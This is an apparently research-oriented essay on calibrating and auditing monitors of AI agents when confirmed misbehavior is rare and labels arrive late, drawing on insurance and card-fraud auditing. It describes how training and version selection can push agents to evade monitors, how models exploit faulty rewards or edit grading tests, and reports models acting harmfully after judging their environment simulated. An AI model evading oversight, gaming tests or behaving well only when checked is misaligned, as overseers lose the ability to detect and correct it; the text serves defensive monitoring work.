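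A stable model can still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable model is close to the best one when the model has only a weak effect on the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst possible model. The theory also assumes that the developer learns the correct labels and that a given model always produces the same data. If a developer retrains only on reviewed alerts, the monitor may stop changing simply because its misses never enter the training set.

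How adversaries adapt also depends on how quickly each side updates. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues showed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the side that updates more slowly in effect moves first. If a company retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to plan for how the filter will react. If the filter stays the same for months, they only need to get past the current version.

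A developer who waits months for confirmed labels will usually adapt more slowly than the people and agents being monitored. Someone whose request the monitor blocks learns this immediately, and training can change an agent thousands of times before the developer updates the monitor. The developer should therefore choose a monitor based on how well it will work after others adapt to it, which calls for a wide margin and evidence that is hard to hide.

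### Which claims an insurer should investigate

Insurers can also try to discourage fraud before it happens. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, modeled policyholders who differ in how much it bothers them to cheat, which the researchers call the moral cost of fraud. Ignoring policyholders' aversion to risk, the expected gain from a false claim is:

expected gain = (1 − Q) · t − Q · B

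Here Q is the chance that the insurer investigates a fraudulent claim, t is the payout and B is the fine. A policyholder files a false claim if the expected gain outweighs their moral reluctance to cheat. Raising Q therefore deters some potential cheaters, starting with the most reluctant.

An insurer checks each claim for red flags, such as altered documents or pressure for a quick settlement. Dionne and colleagues proved that it should rank combinations of red flags by how much more common they are in fraudulent claims than in honest ones, then investigate every claim above a cutoff and none below. Earlier theory had favored random audits, because investigating every claim costs more than deterrence requires. The cutoff rule is consistent with that theory because claimants don't control which red flags the insurer will see, so investigation still looks random to them.

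The researchers applied the model to car insurance claims from a large European company, where the average claim was €1,284 and an investigation cost €280. They estimated that 8% of claims were fraudulent. If investigations had no deterrent effect, the insurer should investigate a claim when its probability of fraud exceeds 280/1,284, or about 22%. Under this rule it would investigate 9% of all claims, including 67% of the fraudulent ones, and save about €21 million of the €51 million it was losing to fraud.

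Deterrence lowers the cutoff for investigating a claim. Investigating a claim with a 15% chance of being fraudulent recovers €193 on average, which is €87 less than the investigation costs. But if every 15 such investigations deter one false claim that the insurer would otherwise have paid, they roughly pay for themselves.

This is why the insurer has to commit to its audits. Once claims have arrived, auditing can no longer deter them, so the insurer can save money by skipping investigations that cost more than they recover. If policyholders expect it to skip them, the deterrent disappears. Dionne and colleagues conclude that an investigation unit shouldn't be run as a profit center. They also warn against paying investigators the same bonus for every fraud they find, because investigators would then concentrate on the groups of policyholders where fraud is easiest to find.

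Developers face the same temptation to skip random audits, even if nothing can deter an agent. Random audits turn up far less misbehavior per review than alerts do, so reviewers who are judged by how much they find will stop doing them. The developer has to set aside time for audits in advance.

Dionne and colleagues showed that a cutoff rule is still best when some fraudsters can hide warning signs, as long as the signs remain informative. Suppose a sign appears in 40% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones. If half of all fraudsters can hide it, it still appears in 20% of fraudulent claims and remains useful, but if three-quarters can hide it, it is equally common in fraudulent and honest claims and no longer helps. To account for hiding, the insurer must recalculate how strongly each combination of signs indicates fraud, and it will catch less fraud for the same number of mistaken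 investigations. The model assumes the insurer knows what share of fraudsters can hide which signs, and it doesn't cover fraudsters who get better at hiding them over time.

An audit rule based on something claimants control is much weaker. Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner, in *Insurance Claims Fraud*, warn that auditing only claims above a certain amount becomes very ineffective once policyholders or repair shops find out about the rule. They also show that an insurer trying to minimize its costs may be better off tolerating some fraud than eliminating it.

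### Three ways behavior can come to fit a monitor

People who misuse agents are the closest counterpart to fraudsters. They can try a request, see whether the monitor blocks it, and change their approach. They have their own goals, so the models of spammers and false claimants apply to them fairly directly. A monitor that only records alerts for later review reveals less to them than one that blocks actions immediately, but it also prevents less harm.

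Training can produce a similar result without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a program scores an agent's attempts at a task, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more common. If an alert lowers the score, the agent can score higher by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't flag, and training rewards both equally. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites several studies in which training models against monitors made their misbehavior harder to detect.

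Developers can create this pressure by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) to the signal used to oversee it. OpenAI had a similar accident and concluded that the accident probably hadn't made its models' reasoning much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the accident raised. OpenAI describes its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor today, but warns that this may change.

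The third route is selection. Suppose a developer tests three versions of an agent on the same million sessions:

| Version | Bad sessions | Monitor's recall | Confirmed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| B | 150 | 80% | 120 |
| C | 200 | 50% | 100 |

The developer sees only the last column and chooses C, although B misbehaves less. If the developer chooses this way at every release, the agents it keeps will tend to be those whose misbehavior the monitor misses. This can happen even if nobody trains an agent against the monitor and the agent doesn't know the monitor exists. Adjusting an agent's instructions until alerts fall has the same effect.

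A low alert count can still mean that an agent has improved, so the developer needs a separate check to find out. Anthropic found that training a model on dilemmas similar to those in one of its safety tests reduced misbehavior in that test but not in assessments it had kept separate.

### Telling adaptation from other drift

Neither a fall in recall nor a rise in detected abuse proves that adversaries have adapted. Stripe's fraud model got worse after a year in use, but Manapat blamed missing data for most of the decline. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, report that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times more abusive free trials from November 2025 to February 2026, with much of the increase at AI companies. That increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or both.

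Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment that separates drift caused by a model from other drift, which ordinary drift detectors can't do. They divide cases into groups by some feature, label every case in one group positive and every case in another negative, and later swap the labels. If the number of cases in a group changes with the group's label, the labels are causing the change. In tests on artificial data, the method raised false alarms up to 20% of the time.

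For a monitor of AI agents, this would mean deliberately ignoring some real misbehavior and blocking some honest work. When training is the suspected cause, a safer experiment is to train two copies of an agent, include the monitor's alerts in the reward for only one, and have reviewers compare them. The developer has to pay for a second training run, so this may be practical only for a small model or a short training period.

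A cheaper approach is to keep a second monitor out of training altogether. The developer never uses this held-out monitor to reward an agent, choose between versions or adjust instructions. Suppose that reviewers normally confirm 160 bad sessions among the working monitor's alerts and 150 among the held-out monitor's. After a new version of the agent comes into use, the working monitor's figure falls to 80:

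| Working monitor | Held-out monitor | Random audits of other sessions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 150 | No more misses than before | The agent's behavior has come to fit the working monitor |
| 80 | 75 | No more misses than before | Misbehavior has halved |
| 80 | 75 | More misses than before | Both monitors miss something new |

The pattern in the first row could also come from ordinary drift, which can affect one monitor more than another. Adaptation is more likely if the gap opened when the developer began training against the working monitor, and if an agent trained without that monitor shows no gap. The pattern in the third row could come from new tasks or from adaptation that also works against the held-out monitor. Random audits are needed to distinguish either from a real improvement, because comparing unlabeled scores can't do so.

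These checks take a lot of review. If the held-out monitor raises as many false alerts as the working one, it will raise about 5,150 alerts a month in total. Reading a random 2,000 of them would confirm about 58 bad sessions if misbehavior hadn't changed and about 30 if it had halved, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. But that would use two-thirds of the 3,000 reviews the team can do each month. The audits are slower. Even if they used all 3,000 reviews, the team would need about eight months of clean audits to rule out the 120 misses a month that a new method could cause.

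The developer also has to avoid using what the held-out monitor finds. Training the agent on those cases, or rejecting a version because of them, lets the monitor influence the agents it is supposed to measure. The developer would still have to respond to serious harm, but could then stop treating the monitor as held out and replace it with a new one, which would need its own testing.

Two experiments suggest that retesting a monitor on a fixed set of labeled responses can reveal whether training has made it less effective. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports passing the same 553 responses through a model before and after training, using unchanged monitors that read the model's internal state. A monitor used to adjust the model's reward still flagged nearly all of the cheating responses after training. But when the model was penalized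 directly for the monitor's score, the monitor used in training flagged nothing by the end. Because the responses were the same, a change in the agent's tasks can't explain this result. The test shows whether a monitor recognizes existing examples, but not whether it would catch new misbehavior by the trained model.

The other result is more encouraging. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against probes that read their internal state, then fitted new probes from scratch. The new probes separated harmful from benign examples almost as well as probes on the original models. A developer with labeled examples might therefore be able to replace a monitor that training has made ineffective. But the main test used equal numbers of harmful and benign examples from the same source as the training data, which is far easier than finding one bad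 session in 5,000.

Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it will work. Yan and Hewitt trained models without a monitor on faulty rewards, such as one for code that failed some of its tests. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning then flagged an average of 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward. The reasoning mostly discussed the task as the prompt described it, whatever the reward had taught the model to do. Random audits should therefore cover agents' actions as well as their reasoning.

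### Could audits deter an AI agent?

Deterrence clearly applies to people who misuse agents, since they can lose their accounts or face prosecution, and they may hear that others were caught. Dionne and colleagues extended their model to policyholders who estimate the audit rate from cases they hear about, and the main results still held.

For the agents themselves, the case in favor is that deterrence needs only behavior that responds to expected consequences. If training rewards an agent by G for successful cheating and penalizes it by B when a reviewer catches it, cheating has a positive expected reward when:

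(1 − Q) · G > Q · B

This has the same form as the false claimant's calculation, but the agent doesn't have to calculate anything, because training alone can make cheating rarer. Some agents may also respond to what they read about their situation. In Anthropic's simulated tests, two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. If agents behave better when they expect real consequences, audits they can't predict might extend that behavior to more sessions.

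Deterrence may not work on AI agents, because an agent could have nothing to lose from being caught. A policyholder who pays a fine remembers it and bears the loss, whereas an agent's session ends and any correction is made to a later version of the model. Telling an agent that reviewers may read its logs can affect its behavior only if training has given it some tendency to act on such information. Even then, it might behave well only where it expects a check.

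Penalties in training also create the pressure described earlier, because if a monitor decides which sessions to penalize, the agent can avoid the penalty by avoiding the monitor's alerts. Random audits are harder to avoid because chance decides which sessions reviewers read, but they are rare. At 3,000 reviews per million sessions, Q is 0.3%, and to deter cheating the penalty would have to be more than 332 times the reward. An agent that cheated in 100 training sessions would have a 74% chance of receiving no penalty, so it would seldom have any penalties to learn from. A developer could audit a larger share of training sessions, but it would then need separate audits, kept out of training, to measure the result.

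Even in insurance, the size of the deterrent effect is uncertain. Dionne and colleagues couldn't observe how strongly audits deter fraud, so they left deterrence out of their main estimate and made assumptions about it elsewhere. The savings they calculated came entirely from catching false claims. A developer can likewise justify its audits by the misbehavior they find and by their help in measuring how much the detector misses, without assuming that audits change how agents behave.

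## How can scores be corrected with only a handful of confirmed cases?

Twenty confirmed bad sessions are usually enough to estimate how far to shift all of a monitor's scores up or down together, but not to re-estimate the curve that turns scores into probabilities. The simplest correction requires only the change in the base rate. More flexible corrections require more confirmed cases, and none of them can fix a monitor that no longer ranks bad sessions above harmless ones.

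### When only the base rate has changed

Bayes' rule splits the odds that a session is bad into two factors:

P(bad | x) / P(harmless | x) = [b / (1 − b)] × [P(x | bad) / P(x | harmless)]

Here x is what the monitor sees and b is the base rate. Suppose the base rate changes to b′, but bad sessions still look the way bad sessions did and harmless ones the way harmless ones did. The second factor then stays the same, so:

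new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

If the base rate rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, the odds for every session rise by a factor of about 5. A score of 3% corresponds to odds of 0.031, which rise to 0.155, a probability of about 13%. The developer can instead leave the scores alone and lower the threshold, since a threshold of 0.2% on the old scores flags the same sessions as one of 1% on the corrected scores.

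The developer can estimate the multiplier from alerts. In the running example, true alerts rise from 160 to 800 while false ones stay near 5,000, so the odds that an alert is real also rise fivefold. If reviewers read 145 random alerts, they will find about 20 bad sessions. With so few bad sessions, the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from about 3 to 8, and the corrected 3% score could be from 9% to 20%. This correction is imprecise, but it is much closer to the true probability than the original 3%.

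This works only if the monitor's recall hasn't changed. In the month when half of the 200 bad sessions use a new method, true alerts fall from 160 to about 81, as if the base rate had halved. The correction would halve every score and lower the estimated number of misses from 40 to 20, even though the monitor actually missed about 120.

### Scores from a rebalanced training set

The same arithmetic corrects the distortion caused by undersampling, which means discarding most of the genuine payments before training. Engineers often do this because fraud is so rare, and it is why the Worldline classifiers' scores were far too high.

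Dal Pozzolo (2015), in *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, gives the correction. If engineers keep all the frauds and a random share β of the genuine payments, they multiply the odds of fraud by 1/β. Multiplying by β undoes this:

p′ = β · p_s / (β · p_s − p_s + 1)

Here p_s is the score from the rebalanced model and p′ is the corrected score. In a public data set with 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, balancing the classes means keeping about 0.17% of the genuine payments. The correction changes a score of 50% to 0.17%, which is the base rate, and a score of 95% to 3.2%.

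A developer who corrects the scores also has to lower the threshold. Keeping it at 50% would flag only payments that the rebalanced model had scored above 99.8%.

Dal Pozzolo tested the formula on 17 other data sets with three learning methods. He measured calibration by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. With all three methods, the corrected scores did better than the uncorrected ones, though models trained on all the data ranked slightly better. On the card payments, the correction generally helped most when he had discarded the most genuine payments.

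### Estimating the base rate without labels

If the developer has no new labels at all, it can try to infer the new base rate from the monitor's scores on current traffic. A method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 uses expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two estimates until they agree:

1. Start with the old base rate as a guess.
2. Correct every session's score for the current guess, using the odds formula.
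3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

Black-box shift estimation applies to the monitor the formula that corrected the cheap model judge's count, with recall r and false positive rate f taken from earlier labeled data:

base rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

It has the same weakness here. With r at 80% and f at 0.5%, the formula gives the correct total of 200 bad sessions in the running example. If the false positive rate rises to 0.51% without the developer knowing, the estimate becomes 326. If it falls to 0.48%, the estimate becomes −52.

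An error of 0.01 percentage points in f changes the estimate by about 126 cases per million, whatever the base rate. That is an error of 6% for card fraud, with about 2,000 frauds per million payments, but 63% for the developer's 200 bad sessions. Even if the true value of f stays at exactly 0.5%, the number of false alerts varies by chance by about 70 a month, which shifts the estimate by about 90.

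EM gives the same answer as the formula for a monitor with only two possible scores, except that EM's answer can't go below zero. EM can do better when the monitor gives a full range of scores, particularly if some scores occur almost only in bad sessions. But it still relies on harmless sessions getting the same scores as before.

That assumption often fails. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested corrections for language-model judges that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. When only the share of correct answers was artificially changed, EM lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while knowing the true share would have lowered it to 0.173. When a judge moved to a different kind of task, such as from mathematics to summarization, EM made the scores worse in 49% of cases.

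Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method is guaranteed to correct scores using only unlabeled data. Two different situations can produce the same unlabeled data, which also limits drift tests without labels. If 25% of answers are correct in one situation and 75% in the other, a method that gives the same probability in both will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

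### Fitting a curve to 20 bad sessions

With some labels, the developer can fit a correction directly. The usual form works with the logarithm of the odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(new score) = a + c · logit(old score)

Fixing the slope c at 1 and fitting only the intercept a gives the base-rate correction again. A fivefold rise in the odds corresponds to an intercept of 1.6. Platt scaling fits both the slope and the intercept, so it can also correct scores that are too extreme or too close together. Isotonic regression uses no formula and requires only that risk never falls as the score rises. It takes the observed share of bad sessions at each score and averages the shares of neighboring scores where the higher score has the lower share.

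In an invented example, the odds of misbehavior have doubled at every score. Reviewers read 70 sessions at each of four scores and find 20 bad ones among the 280. The top row shows the average session below the monitor's threshold, which had a 0.004% chance of being bad in the running example:

| Old score | True chance now | Bad sessions found | Intercept only | Platt | Isotonic | Platt, slope held near 1 |
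|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | 0.008% | Not reviewed | 0.008% | 0.11% | 4.3% | 0.010% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 3 | 3.9% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| 4% | 7.7% | 5 | 7.7% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| 8% | 14.8% | 9 | 14.9% | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.7% |

By chance, reviewers found three bad sessions at the lowest score they checked, where they would find 1.4 on average. Because of this excess, the Platt fit estimates the slope at 0.63, although the true value is 1. An error at least this large occurs about one time in four.

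The errors are modest among the scores that reviewers checked but severe far below them. For the 994,841 unflagged sessions, the intercept-only fit implies about 80 misses, which is correct, while the Platt fit implies about 1,100. Isotonic regression has no data below 1%, so it normally extends its lowest step to all lower scores, which would imply about 43,000 misses.

Audits that find no bad sessions can still help here. If the Platt fit were right, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions would be entirely harmless only about 4% of the time. Adding such a sample to the data would therefore bring the fit's estimates closer to the true rates.

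The last column uses a prior, which is a statement of what the developer expects before seeing the new labels. The prior here is that the slope is probably between 0.8 and 1.2. The fit then minimizes:

−log-likelihood + (c − 1)² / (2 × 0.1²)

The second term penalizes slopes far from 1, and the best slope becomes 0.97. The estimated number of misses falls from about 1,100 to 100. The developer could put a similar but weaker prior on the intercept, so that a month with two or three confirmed cases hardly moves the scores.

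The example favors simple corrections because the true slope hadn't changed. If it had fallen to 0.6, the prior would have hidden most of the change, and reviewers would need roughly 200 bad sessions before the data carried as much weight as the prior. The developer should base the width of the prior on how much the slope moved in past recalibrations, including those for earlier versions of the agent.

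### What happens with language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab used small samples to correct judges' scores on new tasks. Eight judges scored answers in eight kinds of task, and the researchers fitted corrections either to 24 labels from another task or to 16 labels from the new one. The uncorrected scores had an average Brier score of 0.414.

| Correction | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
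|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |

Temperature scaling, which estimates only the slope, beat Platt scaling, which estimates two numbers. A few labels from the new task helped more than a larger set from an old one. In 20% of the Platt fits to another task's labels, the slope fell to almost zero, so every answer got nearly the same probability. This tended to happen when almost all of the 24 answers were right or almost all were wrong.

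Rare misbehavior makes that problem much worse, because 16 random sessions would almost certainly all be harmless. The number of labels in the smaller class is what counts, so the developer needs 16 or 20 bad sessions, not just 16 or 20 labels in total.

Temperature scaling would also be a poor choice for rare misbehavior. A temperature that raised a 3% score to 13% would raise a score of 0.004% to 0.43%, whereas the base-rate correction would raise it to 0.02%. Fitting only the intercept is just as simple and suits the problem better.

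A correction can fix the average and still lead to bad decisions. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' ratings with those of workers. Isotonic regression almost eliminated the average error, but applying a threshold to the corrected ratings to estimate how many outputs workers would accept gave a typical error of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the overall error to at most 0.1 points, but a constant that ignored the judge did about as well. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the scores distinguish good cases from bad ones.

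Flexible corrections become more attractive when labels are plentiful. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) cites research in which isotonic regression matched the distribution of human ratings best, but proposes matching percentiles instead, so that a judge's 90th-percentile score becomes the 90th-percentile human score. For a monitor, the important percentiles are at the extreme top, where a small sample has almost no examples. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) recommends using separate labels to test whether the available data can support a more complex correction. With 20 bad sessions, setting aside half for that test leaves only 10 to fit the correction.

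### Using labels that came from alerts

Most of a developer's labels come from alerts, which is less of a problem for recalibration than for measuring recall. The recalibration curve gives the chance that a session with a given score is bad. Choosing sessions for review by score alone doesn't change that chance, so the developer can use the labels without weighting them. In the example with 280 reviews, reviewers read as many sessions scoring 8% as sessions scoring 1%, although low scores are far more common.

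The developer needs inverse-probability weights if something other than the score also affected which sessions reviewers read, such as a second monitor's verdict. The weights can waste most of the information in a small sample. A common measure of how much remains is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose 19 of the 20 bad sessions came from alerts, with a weight of 1 each, and one came from a 1% random audit, with a weight of 100. The effective sample size is 119² / 10,019, or about 1.4. If the score alone determined which sessions were reviewed, the developer should therefore fit the curve without weights and use the weights only to estimate totals.

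User reports need different handling because people report only bad sessions. If the developer added 10 reported sessions to the 280 reviewed ones, the number of bad cases would rise from 20 to 30 while the number of harmless ones stayed the same. The intercept would then be too high, for the same reason that undersampling inflates scores. Reported sessions can still show whether the monitor ranks bad sessions highly.

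If all the labels come from alerts, the curve below the threshold is a guess based on the curve above it. Reweighting old labels can fill that gap only if they include sessions like the ones the developer needs to judge. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, weighting recovered nearly all of the possible improvement in artificial data where the old and new cases overlapped. When judges moved between real tasks, the old and new questions barely resembled each other, and weighting made no difference.

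### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Sometimes a developer doesn't need accurate probabilities, only confidence that a threshold keeps errors below a limit. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets such thresholds for a system that stops agent runs likely to fail. At each of an agent's first six steps, a probe reads the model's internal state and estimates the chance of failure. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the run to save computing power. The more serious error is stopping a run that would have succeeded.

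The researchers used exact binomial bounds, also called Clopper–Pearson bounds. Suppose that k of n successful runs in a labeled sample would survive a given threshold. The lower bound on the true survival rate is the value p for which:

P(k or more of n runs survive, if the true rate is p) = 5%

At each step, the system picks the threshold that stops the most runs while keeping this bound above the required rate. If no threshold qualifies, it stops no runs at that step. When all n successful runs survive, the bound is 0.05^(1/n), so guaranteeing a survival rate of 98% takes at least 149 successful runs, and 99% takes 299.

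With a target of letting 90% of successful runs finish, the system cut the text the agent generated by 60% in the best case. In a harder environment, where a weak model succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, it cut the text by about 4% or less because it had too few successes to justify stopping many runs.

Ruan and colleagues also tried a less strict rule that meets its target only on average over possible samples. With a target of 95%, it let 93% and 94% of successful runs finish for two of the three models. The exact bound kept all three above 96% but saved less.

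A monitor's false-positive rate is much easier to guarantee than its recall. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the developer can set a threshold from ordinary sessions without any confirmed misbehavior. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) does this with 3,846 harmless records. With the false-positive limit set at 1%, one language-model classifier flagged 23 of them, or 0.6%. Its scores were whole numbers from 0 to 100, so many records tied and the researchers couldn't set a threshold that flagged exactly 1%.

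Measuring recall requires sessions with confirmed misbehavior. If a threshold catches all 20 such sessions in a representative sample, the developer can be 95% confident that recall is at least 86%. If it misses one, that lower bound falls to 78%, and if it misses four, to 60%. The sample must come from somewhere other than the monitor's own alerts, because recall measured on those alerts would always be 100%.

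The guarantee also applies only to cases like those in the sample. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold for a probe that predicts whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in its data. The bound put the false alarm rate below 9%, but the rate on new cases was 18.7%. If the new cases were like the old ones, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of the same problem for detectors of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) when developers set thresholds on curated prompts that differ from what real users write.

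The developer should set the false alarm limit for whole sessions, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each check. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. For the same reason, Ruan and colleagues certify all their thresholds together on a fresh set of runs. If two thresholds each let through 98% of successful runs, together they may let through only 96%.

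### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal methods keep adjusting a threshold so that the long-run error rate approaches a target even when the data drift. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each case, chosen to contain the right one a certain share of the time. For a monitor the set might be "harmless", "bad" or both, and the developer could send the sessions marked "both" to a reviewer. After each label arrives, the method updates its permitted error level α_t:

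α_next = α_t + γ · (target error rate − err)

Here err is 1 if the set left out the right label and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of each step. With a target error rate of 10% and a γ of 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.009, which makes later sets larger and so more likely to include the right label. A correct set raises the level by 0.001. The level stays the same on average only if one set in ten is wrong.

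El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what late labels do to this guarantee. If labels arrive τ steps late, each result can affect only the level used τ steps later, so the method in effect runs τ separate sequences, each learning from a fraction of the data. After T steps, if every sequence starts at the level α₁:

|average error − target| ≤ (τ / T) · (m / γ + 1), where m is the larger of α₁ and 1 − α₁

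With a starting level of 10%, a γ of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the average error is guaranteed to be within 0.9 percentage points of the target when there is no extra delay (τ = 1). With a delay of 30 steps, it is only guaranteed to be within 27 points. Restoring the 0.9-point guarantee at that delay would take 300,000 steps.

Other methods lose less when labels arrive late. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), the main constant in one bound rises only from about 0.12 to 0.16 when the maximum delay grows from one step to five. The algorithm in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) starts a new copy of itself whenever all existing copies are waiting for labels. The main term of its bound grows with the square root of the number of copies, so it is about ten times larger with 100 labels outstanding.

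These are long-run averages, and a threshold can be badly wrong for weeks while the average looks fine. El Halabi and Brandt show that the error at a given moment depends on how far the best level moves during the delay. In the simplest drift they simulate, the correlation between old and new errors depends on the delay divided by the period over which old errors remain informative. 37% of the correlation remains when the two are equal, and 5% when the delay is three times as long as that period.

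The rarity of misbehavior is a bigger obstacle than the delay in discovering it. A monitor that calls everything harmless meets a 10% error target, since it is wrong only 0.02% of the time. To control recall, the method would have to count errors on bad sessions alone. With 20 bad sessions, T is 20, and the bound in the example rises to more than 400 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee anything. Adaptive methods are therefore useful for controlling false positives but can't guarantee recall with so few bad sessions.

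They also normally require the outcome of every prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. For each case, its method either makes a prediction and never receives the outcome, or requests the label and makes no prediction. It requests labels at random and uses inverse-probability weights to estimate how every candidate threshold would have performed.

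They tested it with a classifier that sorted prompts to language models as safe or as one of 13 types of risk. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade detection. The method used labels for only about 5% of cases, while standard adaptive conformal inference used every label. The method's prediction sets were still only slightly larger than the standard method's when both contained the right answer equally often.

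The guarantee is weaker than that result suggests. For a stream of a million sessions and 32 candidate thresholds, the method would request about 10,000 labels, over three times what the team in the running example can review in a month. Even then, the expected share of correct sets could be 4.7 percentage points below the chosen level. The guarantee also assumes that the monitor's decisions don't affect the cases, so it doesn't cover people who change their approach after the monitor blocks them.

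### When the monitor needs retraining

The developer can test whether the monitor still ranks sessions well enough for recalibration to help. To do this, the developer sets the threshold to give the highest false positive rate it can tolerate and counts how many independently found bad sessions the monitor catches. If the monitor catches most of them, recalibration is enough.

*SpecGuard* (2026) detects hidden triggers in a language model's input from how often the model accepts text proposed by another model. On clean inputs, the average acceptance rate ranged from 68% for summaries to 83% for mathematics problems, so a threshold set on one was wrong for the other. But triggered inputs had much lower average rates in every domain, and the detector's AUC was 0.874 even for summaries, the hardest domain. A new threshold for each domain could therefore correct much of the error.

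Gao reports the opposite case, in which one version of the probe for malicious instructions had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases where the agent followed the instructions, at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. In a separate test on predicting refusals, setting aside more data for calibration still left detection below the required level. More labels can make a threshold more reliable without helping it separate cases that the monitor gives similar scores.

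In the running example, lowering the threshold to make up for poor ranking would mean flagging most of the traffic. To get back to 80% recall in the month with the new method, the monitor would have to catch all 100 sessions of the old kind and 60 of the new. Because the new ones score like honest work, it would need to flag about 60% of all traffic, or 600,000 sessions a month.

A few misses can reveal this problem if the developer looks at where they rank. Normally, 30 of the monitor's 40 misses are in the top 1% of unflagged scores. With the new method, only about 16 of 120 are. If users report three misses, the chance that none is in the top 1% is less than 2% in a normal month, but 65% with the new method. This assumes that users notice high- and low-scoring misses equally often. If they mostly notice kinds that the monitor has always scored low, the developer should compare the reports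 with earlier reports instead of with all misses.

A fitted slope near zero is another warning, since it suggests that higher scores no longer indicate much higher risk. With 20 bad sessions it isn't conclusive, because Afrin and Shihab's slopes often collapsed just from too few labels. If the slope stays near zero as labels accumulate, or misses keep appearing among the lowest scores, the developer should stop adjusting the curve and retrain the classifier.

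Retraining should focus on the part of the ranking that produces alerts. In an exploratory test by Gao, training the refusal probe specifically for low false alarm rates reduced its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection from 78% to 81% at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms. A version trained for a 5% false alarm rate did worse than the original probe, so each such change needs to be tested.

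The developer also has to hold back some confirmed cases to check whether retraining worked. If it trains on 10 of its 20 examples of the new method and the classifier catches 8 of the other 10, the developer can be 95% confident only that recall on that method is above 49%.

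## What happens when the agent or the monitor is replaced before the labels arrive?

Fraud labels can take up to six months to arrive, but AI developers now replace models within weeks. Many late labels therefore describe an agent that is no longer in use. A developer can still use them to test a new monitor by running it on stored sessions. They are much less informative about a new agent, which will act differently.

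### Labels that arrive after the agent has gone

Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The four differ in price and ability, so they aren't successive versions of one product. But Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app seven weeks after Argon's launch. In July, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google aims to release its smaller Flash models "almost at a monthly cadence".

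Suppose a developer replaces an agent after seven weeks and, as in the earlier example, 40% of outstanding reports of misbehavior arrive every 30 days. Only about a third of the reports about that agent will arrive by then. If the developer replaces agents monthly, the share falls to about a fifth.

The break-in from January 2026 that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the other three, partly because it trained that version on a considerably different mix of tasks from its newer models. The label was correct, but the model it described had become less important by the time the label arrived.

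Labels probably stay useful longer when people cause the misbehavior than when the agent does. Someone who has learned to disguise a request for malicious software can try the same disguise on the next agent, but an agent's own misbehavior, such as editing the tests that grade it, may disappear or get worse with the next round of training.

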